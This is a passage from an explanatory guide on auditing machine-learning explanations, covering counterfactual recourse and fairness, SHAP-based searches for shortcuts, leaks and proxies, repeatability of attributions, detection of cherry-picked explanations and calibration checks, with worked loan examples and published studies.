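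For example, suppose the model predicts x², and people can move x by at most 1 in either direction and want to raise their prediction by at least 0.5. Anyone above x = 0.25 must move right, and anyone below x = −0.25 must move left. Between these points, either direction works. A useful explanation must therefore be a positive number above 0.25 and a negative number below −0.25. If it changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere between them, where it gives a person no direction even though both would work.

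Counterfactual explanations can give opposite advice to two people whose records are almost the same. For example, suppose a model with two features refuses everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it. The shortest way out is directly away from the centre, so two people just either side of the centre are told to move in opposite directions.

The theorem also covers SHAP and other attribution methods. However, Fokkema and colleagues show that the closest counterfactual is robust if the accepted records form a convex set, meaning that the model also accepts any blend of two records it accepts. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but most complex models do not. Ignoring exact ties between counterfactuals does not solve the problem, even if they are rare, because everyone near a tie has a neighbour who gets quite different advice.

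Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving each person several explanations that together cover many or all of the directions that work. Someone near the centre of the circle and her neighbours would then all hear that any direction works. The loan applicant with a risk of 0.25 would hear about both her income and her debt. If a provider can give only one explanation, Fokkema and colleagues would put usefulness first. A reviewer who finds that similar applicants got different advice should therefore check whether each applicant's advice works before treating the difference as an error.

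### Comparing recourse between groups

Counterfactuals can also help a reviewer look for unfair treatment. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists the difficulty of obtaining recourse and access to it among the ways explanations can be unfair. Two groups may have the same refusal rate but face very different obstacles to getting a better decision.

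Suppose the bank refuses 100 people in each of two equally large groups. Waiting until a missed payment is no longer recent takes 1 point of effort, and raising income or lowering debt takes 4. An applicant with high debt and a missed payment but no income problem can simply wait, which takes 1 point. An applicant with all three problems has to lower her debt, which takes 4.

| Refused applicants | Group A | Group B |
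|---|---|---|
| High debt and a missed payment (cost 1) | 75 | 25 |
| All three problems (cost 4) | 25 | 75 |
| Average cost of recourse | 1.75 | 3.25 |

A comparison of refusal rates would show no difference, although recourse costs the second group almost twice as much.

A comparison of recourse between groups depends on how the reviewer scores the difficulty of each change. If one group has more trouble finding well-paid work, giving an increase in income the same score for everyone will hide part of the gap. The reviewer should also count people with no recourse separately, because leaving them out makes their group's average difficulty look lower. Unless the search is exact, a gap may arise because the software found worse counterfactuals for one group. Even a real gap does not show whether the model or the groups' circumstances caused it.

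Averages also hide differences in the changes people need. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that sorts refused people into subgroups with a small decision tree and finds one shared change for each subgroup. A reviewer could use it to see whether a group's main obstacle is, for example, income or debt.

### Flipping a protected attribute

Another common test is to change only a person's sex or race in the data and rerun the model. If the decision changes, it depends on that attribute, which may be evidence of discrimination. The model may still be unfair even if the decision stays the same.

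Suppose the applicant with a risk of 0.25 is a woman whose employer underpays her because of her sex. The loan model does not use sex, so changing it in her record leaves her risk at 0.25. But if she were a man, her income would be higher, her risk would be 0.15 and she would get the loan. Popoola and Sheppard explain a stricter standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same when the attribute changes in a causally consistent way. Here that means changing her income as well as her sex, and the model fails the standard because her predicted risk falls to 0.15.

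A search for the closest counterfactual can miss an attribute even when the model uses it directly. In Wachter and colleagues' law school experiment, the counterfactuals for the three white students changed only their exam scores, while those for both Black students also changed their race to white. The same network made all five predictions, so someone who saw only the white students' explanations could have wrongly concluded that the network did not use race.

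Testing counterfactual fairness requires assumptions about how a person's life would have differed if, for example, their sex had been different. Data on existing applicants alone cannot settle these assumptions. Reviewers who disagree about whether a woman's low pay is due to her sex will reach different conclusions about the same model, so a report has to state the test's causal assumptions.

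## Using explanations to look for shortcuts, leaks and proxies

Rerunning a model with one feature changed shows how much that feature matters, but the reviewer first has to choose which feature to change. A credit or hospital model may have hundreds of features, so reviewers often rank them by SHAP value and investigate the surprising ones, mainly to look for shortcuts, leaks and proxies.

### How the three faults differ

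A branch code could be a shortcut. Suppose many of the bank's past defaults came from one branch, where a careless manager, who has since left, approved almost everyone. The branch code would predict default in the old records but not among new applicants.

A leak is a feature that records the outcome, or something that happened because of it. Suppose the bank's records include calls from its debt collectors, and that half of past defaulters got a call but nobody who repaid did. A model trained on these records predicts default for anyone who got a call and a lower risk for everyone else. New applicants never have a call on record, so the model underestimates the risk for all of them. If the small loan model gives the true risks, the applicant with low income and high debt would score 0.14 instead of 0.25, and the bank would lend to her. In the independent population described earlier, the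 average prediction would be about 10%, although 17% of applicants would default.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute such as race or sex. Suppose a bank's model adds 0.10 to an applicant's predicted risk of default for living in a certain district, where 60% of one ethnic group live but only 10% of another. The district then adds 0.06 to the first group's average predicted risk and 0.01 to the second's, although the model never receives anyone's ethnicity. A proxy may predict default accurately for years, so the model can pass a test on new data. Whether the bank may use the proxy is a legal and moral question.

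### The search

A reviewer can look for all three faults in the same way:

1. Before computing any attributions, list the features that should matter and those that should not, with help from someone who knows the field. Note when each feature enters the records, because anything recorded after the decision may be a leak.
2. Rank the features by their influence across many cases, usually by their mean absolute SHAP value.
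3. Inspect the surprises. A feature may rank too high or too low, or push predictions in an odd direction, as in a well-known pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk.
4. Turn each surprise into a hypothesis that a test could refute, such as "the model scores applicants from this branch as riskier, whatever their finances".
5. Test the hypothesis by changing the feature, by retraining the model without it, and by trying the model on data where the suspected shortcut is absent.

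In the independent population, the mean absolute SHAP values are 0.070 for debt and 0.048 each for income and the missed payment. Suppose the model also uses an old product code that adds 0.30 to the risk of the 2% of applicants who have it. The code's mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.012, because it makes almost no difference to the other 98%. A reviewer who looks only at the top of the ranking would miss it, so ranking features by their largest values as well is useful.

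The tests in the last step measure different things. Changing the branch code and rerunning the model shows whether the model uses the code, which SHAP values alone cannot establish, as Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies. Retraining without the code shows whether performance holds up, though it may do so only because another feature, such as the applicant's postcode, reveals the branch. Testing on applicants from other branches shows how well the model does without the shortcut.

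### Finding the shortcut in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several research groups published neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a problem because of where the training images came from. In a typical dataset, the positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from the archive of a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that a system trained on such data can "just learn to recognize datasets".

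DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. (If that means half of the AUC above the 0.5 of random guessing, an AUC of 0.98 would fall to 0.74.) Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original ones, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

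The researchers also ruled out some other causes of the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, and the networks still had it when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

To find the cause, they made heat maps with Expected Gradients, an attribution method that, like SHAP, compares each case with background data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the edges of the image, and arrows that appeared only in the positive collection. The arrows are close to a leak, since someone had probably drawn them after the diagnosis to point out signs of disease.

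DeGrave and colleagues then created counterfactual explanations by training other networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but the side markers and image edges changed too.

They confirmed these suspicions by editing X-rays. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log-odds fell by 5.63. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's log-odds by more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's log-odds by more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to be in the positive collection, raised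 the log-odds by 6.57.

The explanations helped to identify the problem that the outside test had revealed. But an outside test can miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both, so this shortcut could help the networks at the Spanish hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

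Reviewers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains the main model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with classifiers that each detect one suspicious property, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a classifier can tell positive from negative X-rays, that property is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public COVID-19 dataset and none in three others that medical professionals had compiled. The bank could similarly try to predict default from the branch code alone.

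### Faults planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real model, so it is hard to know how many a search has missed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by planting faults themselves. They trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

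They compared the heat maps from 15 attribution methods with the map expected from a network that looked only at the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity ranged from 0.78 for KernelSHAP to 0.98. Against a stricter standard, which weighted every part of the background equally, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two scored below 0.1. Most of the methods therefore showed this shortcut, which covered a large and visible part of each picture.

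The heat maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared each image's heat map with the heat map from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a reviewer would have had little chance of spotting the mislabelled images with heat maps.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. Across the three types of heat map, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background shortcut, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected models with other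 faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A loan officer could not check predictions this way, because an application doesn't show whether the applicant will default.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A shortcut is harder to find when the reviewer doesn't know about it and may be looking at images that don't contain it, unlike a background shortcut, which is visible in every picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if it assigned more than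 85% of other images to that class once the planted signal was added to them.

When the researchers explained images that contained the tag, the heat maps from faulty networks did highlight it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to a map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81. But heat maps from networks that did not rely on the tag also partly highlighted it, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three datasets. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run a test, such as the marker swap in the COVID-19 study, not proof of a shortcut.

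On images without the tag, the heat maps gave no clear sign of the fault. For most methods, the maps from faulty and sound networks differed, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, but a reviewer usually has no sound version of the model for comparison. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some were warned about possible shortcuts and others were not. The table shows their median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" recommend the model:

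| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations were less enthusiastic about the faulty model than people who saw none, but they did not reject it. Even with a warning, only the group using TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how much a network relies on concepts that the user names, such as "hospital tag", so it can only test for shortcuts the user already suspects.

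The 2022 study did not test SHAP itself, and both studies used only images. Shortcuts are in some ways easier to spot in tables, because every column has a name and "branch code" is easier to question than a patch of pixels. But a shortcut that depends on how someone prepared the data, as the blur did, may not have its own column. For example, if clerks rounded incomes in the files of people who defaulted, a model could learn to associate round numbers with default. SHAP would attribute the effect to income, which would not look suspicious.

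### Copies that hide a feature

A shortcut can also rank lower because several columns contain the same information. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, studied this problem in models that detect malicious Windows programs. The features describe parts of the same file, such as its text strings and the frequency of each byte, so many of them are closely related. Security analysts use SHAP to check whether a detector has learned to recognise malicious behaviour or only quirks of its training data.

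In one experiment with a LightGBM detector, Mohseni and colleagues added an exact copy of each of 20 features. The total attribution of the original features fell from 4.08 to 2.06, while the copies received 2.26 and the detector remained just as accurate. With up to 100 copies per feature group, the originals lost about 45% of their attribution on average. In a second detector, which used XGBoost, the average loss was 38%, but some groups lost more than 80% and others briefly gained.

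Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed and blame SHAP for the shift. But they also explain the pattern by how the trees choose between identical columns, which happens only during training. This suggests that they retrained the detectors with the copies included. If so, the retrained detectors used the copies, and the SHAP values correctly reflected that.

The experiment still matters for a reviewer who relies on a ranking. Suppose a shortcut in the loan data would rank first if it were in a single column, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.09. If the same information is in three columns and the model uses them equally, each gets 0.03 and ranks below income. The reviewer can avoid this by grouping closely related columns and adding up their SHAP values for each applicant before averaging.

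### Proxies and discrimination

A SHAP chart for the model with the district feature would show "district", not "ethnicity", so the reviewer needs to know who lives in the district to recognise it as a proxy. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people notice direct bias in a model, but not bias that worked through a proxy.

Conditional SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature that the model never uses. Mohseni and colleagues prove that if a model uses only one feature, a second, unused feature gets half the difference between the average prediction for people with the same value of that feature and the average for everyone. If the two ethnic groups are equally large and district is the model's only feature, ethnicity gets a value of 0.0125 for members of the first group. In a city where the second group mostly lives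 in that district, the value is −0.0125, although the model is the same. The reviewer can learn as much by comparing the groups' average scores, which is simpler and harder to misread as evidence that the model uses ethnicity.

People may overlook even direct discrimination when they have a lot of other information. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants worked with a discriminatory model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. Those who saw the most information followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and were more satisfied with it. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people reported problems with race or gender in the predictions, more than in the groups that saw more information. These groups were small, but the result suggests that a longer explanation is not necessarily a better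 safeguard.

Results are more encouraging when the reviewer can name the problematic features in advance. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) used attributions to detect bias in models that identify hate speech. For these models, a reviewer can list words that refer to race or religion and check how much each contributes to a prediction. The check still worked after training intended to make the models rely less on such features, and it identified bias better than asking a language model to judge.

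Popoola and Sheppard argue that no post-hoc explanation can certify that a model's reasoning is fair. A SHAP chart that shows no unfairness therefore should not count as proof that there is none, though an explanation can still reveal unfairness.

### Which faults a reviewer must suspect first

Attributions are most likely to help a reviewer find a fault they weren't looking for when the fault has its own column in the data or a visible place in the image, appears in the cases the reviewer examines, and looks wrong to someone who knows the field.

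| Fault | Likely to stand out in attributions? | What to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Leak with its own column | Yes, usually near the top of the ranking | Check when the value enters the records |
| Shortcut present in most cases | Often, if it is visible or has a clear name | Change it and rerun the model |
| Shortcut present in few cases | Only if the reviewer examines those cases | Rank features by their largest values |
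| Shortcut spread over several columns | Less likely, because the columns share the credit | Group related columns |
| Shortcut in how the data were prepared | Rarely | Compare the sources of positive and negative cases |
| Proxy | The feature may, but not its link to the protected attribute | Compare the feature and the scores across groups |
| Wrong labels | Rarely | Check a sample of labels against the original records |

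A reviewer can measure how well her team finds shortcuts by planting a fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did. She could retrain a copy of the loan model on records in which a meaningless code marks most of the defaulters, then give it to colleagues without mentioning the code. If only three out of ten find the code, the team's failure to find a shortcut in the real model is weak evidence that there isn't one.

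## Checking whether an explanation is repeatable

A search for shortcuts starts from a ranking of features, and that ranking may come out differently if someone runs the analysis again. So may the reasons a bank gives for refusing a loan. To find out how much an explanation depends on chance, or on the choices of whoever produced it, a reviewer can recompute it for the same people while changing one thing at a time. (Whether similar people get similar explanations, and whether recourse survives retraining, are separate questions.)

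### The procedure

1. **Random seed.** Keep everything else fixed and rerun the explanation software with different seeds. Any differences come from sampling error.
2. **Background sample.** Draw another sample from the same population. Then try a different population, such as approved applicants only.
3. **Retrained model.** Train the model again with a new seed, then on a different sample of the training records.
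4. **Explanation method.** Explain the same prediction with another method.
5. **Party.** Ask someone independent of the provider to produce the explanation from a written description of the procedure.

Testing the seed first gives a baseline for judging changes in the other steps. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the same explanation across every pair of seeds and counts a later change as large only if it exceeds 95% of those differences. For example, if changing the seed alone often moves the SHAP value for debt by 0.01, a shift of 0.008 with a new background sample is weak evidence that the sample matters.

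Changing two things at once can exaggerate the effect of either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 boosted-tree models on breast cancer data with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They called a pair unstable if the order of its two features flipped more than 10% of the time. When each seed also changed the split between training and test data, 162 pairs were unstable. When they fixed the split, the number fell to 102.

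To measure agreement, a reviewer can use the definitions in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which are based on interviews with data scientists. The table applies them to the loan applicant with all three problems. The order of her SHAP values is debt, missed payment, income when the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and missed payment, debt, income in the independent population.

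| Measure | What it records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that are in both lists | 0 for k = 1; 1 for k = 2 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k that are in both lists at the same position | 0 for k = 2 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k that are in both lists with the same sign | 1 for k = 2 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 |
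| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs that are in the same order | 2/3 |

No single measure is enough. The two explanations here share the same top two features but rank them in a different order, so a bank that had to give one main reason for refusal would give a different reason depending on which explanation it used. The reviewer should also choose a k well below the number of features, because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three.

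For the first three steps, she can also compare the SHAP values themselves. Between methods, she can compare only ranks and signs, as 24 of the 25 data scientists told Krishna and colleagues.

Caraker and colleagues also ran the background and retraining steps on neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, using KernelSHAP:

| What changed | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Background sample of 50 cases | 47 (11%) |
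| Background sample of 200 cases | 18 (4%) |
| The network, retrained with new seeds | 380 (87%) |

A larger background sample removed most of the first kind of instability, but it cannot remove the instability that comes from retraining.

### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

Suppose the bank records each applicant's debt twice, at the start and end of the month, and the two entries nearly always match. Depending on the seed, training might produce model A, which uses only the first entry, or model B, which uses only the second. The two models give almost everyone the same risk. For the applicant with all three problems, the SHAP values in the independent population are:

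| Model | Debt, start of month | Debt, end of month | Low income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Average of A and B | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher attribution than another, the ranking puts it higher.
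- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof is short. A complete ranking must put one debt column above the other, for example start-of-month debt above end-of-month debt. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for model B. But end-of-month debt has the higher attribution in model B, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. The opposite order would be unfaithful to model A. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof by computer.

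The bank therefore has to give up one of the three properties. If training is equally likely to pick either column, ranking the features separately for each model will make two retrained models disagree half the time, and always using the same order will be wrong for about half the models. The bank's third option is to report the two features as tied.

Correlated features are likely to cause this problem only if they are also about equally important, because the proof requires two models that rank them in opposite orders. In the breast cancer data, one perimeter measurement and one area measurement had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In the Lending Club loan data, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

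Some training procedures also give the same model whatever the seed, so changing the seed can't show whether an explanation is repeatable. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling in their boosted trees, all 50 models gave identical rankings. Training on different 80% samples of the records made 45 pairs unstable again. A bank that retrains on new data every year would face the same instability.

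### How common reversals are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and compared the importance rankings of pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 datasets, or 68%, at least one such pair appeared in its less common order in more than two of the 20 models. This happened in 40 of the 43 datasets with at least 20 features, but only 12 of the other 34. The paper says that the most important feature changes on retraining in 68% of datasets, but this overstates the result, because the pair that changed order might be well below the top of the ranking.

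A simulation in the same paper is closer to a bank's problem. Caraker and colleagues created 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which may matter little to the applicant. A swap between features that an applicant would address in quite different ways would be more serious.

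Changing the type of model is a harder test. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models of different types that make the same predictions. Their attributions differ, so a reviewer cannot assume that an explanation of one model also applies to a replacement that makes the same decisions.

### Averaging over models, and what it costs

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging their SHAP values and reporting a tie when the data cannot separate two features. They treat features as tied if the average gap between them is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

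Training the models takes the most computation. Limiting the chance of ranking two features in the wrong order to 5% takes about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² retrained models, where Δ is the average gap between the features' importance values and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. With a gap of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, that is 11 models. Halving the gap raises it to 44. If the features are equally important, training more models will not reliably rank one above the other.

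Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which is sometimes too few. For the perimeter and area measurements, averages over 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no disagreement with 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there may have been only one such average. This pair needs about 120 models according to the paper's formula.

Averaging can also make correlated features look less important than the others. In the table above, each debt column falls just below income, although their combined value is 0.11. Adding up the values of related columns avoids this, as it does for copied features in a search for shortcuts.

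An average over models also doesn't explain the model that made the decision. If the bank used model A to refuse the applicant, the end-of-month entry played no part, yet its average value is 0.055. The bank owes her an account of what it did, so it should explain model A and could give the reason as "high debt". Averaging is better suited to general claims, such as which features matter most for predicting default.

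### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that 21 of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets, including KernelSHAP and LIME among the methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for altered copies of a case. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Agreement was much better in one test on images, where LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

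In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people how they dealt with disagreement between explanations. Of the 14 who had encountered it in their work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve it. Only two suggested measuring which explanation matched the model better. When shown conflicting explanations, participants often chose the one that fitted their intuition. This is risky for a reviewer, because an explanation that reveals a fault in the model may look wrong.

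*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but the two rankings of those eight were only weakly correlated (Kendall's tau = 0.43). LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A reviewer who checked only the overlap between the top tens would have missed these differences.

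Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and fill in missing features in the same way. For example, SHAP and changing one input at a time can rank the loan applicant's problems differently because they answer different questions. A reviewer should therefore choose the method that fits her question instead of accepting the result that most methods agree on.

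### When the provider has an interest in the answer

A company debugging its own model wants an accurate explanation. A bank defending a refusal may prefer one that is hard to contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that such a provider can often get a convenient explanation without falsifying anything, because it makes several choices that have no single right answer:

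- The method and its settings. For a typical model of German credit data, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person.
- The model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where the predictions agreed.
- The reference data. In a small constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of only their own group moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another.

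Developers can also build models so that their explanations look harmless.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is good advice for finding discrimination, but an examiner who is checking what the bank told its customers can't ignore the explanations, because a false explanation is itself a finding.

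### Catching selective counterfactuals

A true explanation can still mislead if the provider has withheld a more revealing one. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender who tells a woman that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She follows the advice and gets the loan. But she would also have got it, with no other change, if her record had said she was male. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, so he should have given her that one.

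Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the best one available under the provider's real selection rule. They used a model of census data to test whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking when the provider hid counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

What an auditor with full access to the code, settings and seeds could detect depended on the rule the provider claimed to use. If it claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor could recompute the alternatives and see that closer ones existed. If it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, many counterfactuals tied, and none of the first ten cases showed a problem, though eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten random cases would miss the problem about 43% of the time, and would need to check 36 to have a 95% chance of finding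 it.

When an auditor has only partial access, for example without the seeds, ordinary variation between runs can hide cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues ran the counterfactual search with and without the sensitive features, using many different seeds. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the search without sensitive features produced counterfactuals with fewer changes on average, so an auditor who expected cherry-picked explanations to look worse would often have been wrong.

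Detection is almost impossible with only the explanations. One exception is when the explanations together contradict what the provider says about its model. For example, applicants might pool their explanations and find that a higher income helps women but hurts men. A linear model that uses only income and sex could not behave this way, so a bank that claimed to use one would have to explain the discrepancy.

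Even with full access, a reviewer can confirm only that the provider could have produced the explanation in the way it describes, not how many other seeds, methods or selection rules the provider tried first.

### Safeguards

The provider should therefore fix the specification before seeing any results. For SHAP, this means naming the model version, output scale, background data and software settings. For counterfactuals, it also means stating which features may change, how the software ranks the answers and how it breaks ties. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the random seeds in advance as well, and limiting the search by the number of evaluations instead of by time, since a faster computer would search further in the same time.

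*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes a stricter form of commitment. An institution publishes a diagram of which features affect which others and marks the routes by which a feature such as sex must not influence a decision. It then creates a signed record for each decision, tied to that version of the diagram, so that it cannot later change its assumptions unnoticed.

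If the causal diagram in a provider's specification is wrong, a test that follows the specification can miss discrimination. Kareem and Çeliktaş ran such a test on synthetic loan applicants with deliberate sex discrimination. Using the correct diagram, they found that changing sex along the prohibited routes would alter 43% of decisions. When they left out the direct route from sex to the decision, the figure fell to 1.2%. An outside expert should therefore review the specification before the provider commits to it.

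Next, the reviewer recomputes the explanation independently. She first repeats the declared run exactly to check that the provider followed its own specification. She then uses her own seeds and background sample to see whether the declared run was typical. If the main reason for a refusal changes in a third of her runs, the provider should not present it as settled, even if she can reproduce the original run exactly.

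A reviewer can query the deployed model directly, without relying on the provider's explanations. In the example of the woman refused a loan, changing only her recorded sex and rerunning the model would reveal the problem, whichever counterfactual the lender had chosen to give her. The reviewer should select the cases and the changes herself. She should also resubmit some past applications and compare the scores with those on file, to check that she is testing the model that made the decisions.

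## Measuring calibration

An explanation can be accurate and repeatable even if the score it explains is wrong. To check the scores themselves, a reviewer needs people whose outcomes are known. Suppose the bank ran a trial in which it lent to 1,000 applicants whatever their scores, and recorded who defaulted. To keep the arithmetic short, these applicants have only four different scores:

| Predicted risk | Applicants | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Observed rate | Observed minus predicted |
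|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 350 | 52.5 | 70 | 0.20 | +0.05 |
| 0.25 | 150 | 37.5 | 45 | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 175 | 0.175 | +0.015 |

A model is calibrated at a score r if the outcome occurs with probability r among people who get that score. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = r) = r, where X is a person's features, f(X) is the model's score, and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* calls a model calibrated if this holds for every r from 0 to 1. Going by the observed rates, the loan model is calibrated at 0.05 but not at the other three scores.

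### Levels of calibration

In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration: the average prediction equals the overall rate of the outcome.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the predictions are on average neither too extreme nor too close together.
- Moderate calibration: the prediction is right at every score, as in the formal definition above.
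- Strong calibration: the prediction is right for every combination of features.

Strong calibration is out of reach in practice, but it is useful to know what the third level leaves out. In the loan model, applicants whose only problem is low income and applicants whose only problem is high debt both score 0.15. If the first group defaulted 5% of the time and the second 25%, and the groups were equally large, the model would be calibrated at 0.15 but wrong about everyone with that score. (Checking calibration separately within groups can reveal some of these errors.)

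To check mean calibration, the reviewer divides actual defaults by expected defaults. Here the ratio is 175/160, or 1.09, so the model slightly underestimates risk overall. She can also calculate the calibration intercept, which is the amount she would have to add to everyone's log-odds to make the expected total match the actual one. For the loan data it is 0.12, and a positive intercept means the model underestimates risk.

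The calibration slope measures the spread of the predictions. It is the coefficient on the model's log-odds in a logistic regression that predicts the outcome, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, often because the model has fitted noise in its training data. The slope for the loan data is 0.85.

Both errors can occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease developed on patients from 18 European and American centres. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the model overestimated risk (intercept −1.04) and its predictions were too extreme (slope 0.63).

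The loan model's results are less clear. The 95% confidence intervals, about −0.05 to 0.30 for the intercept and 0.67 to 1.03 for the slope, include the ideal values of 0 and 1. But the 350 applicants who scored 0.15 had 17.5 more defaults than expected, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 13. The intercept and slope can look acceptable even when the model is wrong at particular scores, so the reviewer also needs to see the whole calibration curve.

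### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The model underestimates risk where points lie above the diagonal and overestimates it where they lie below.

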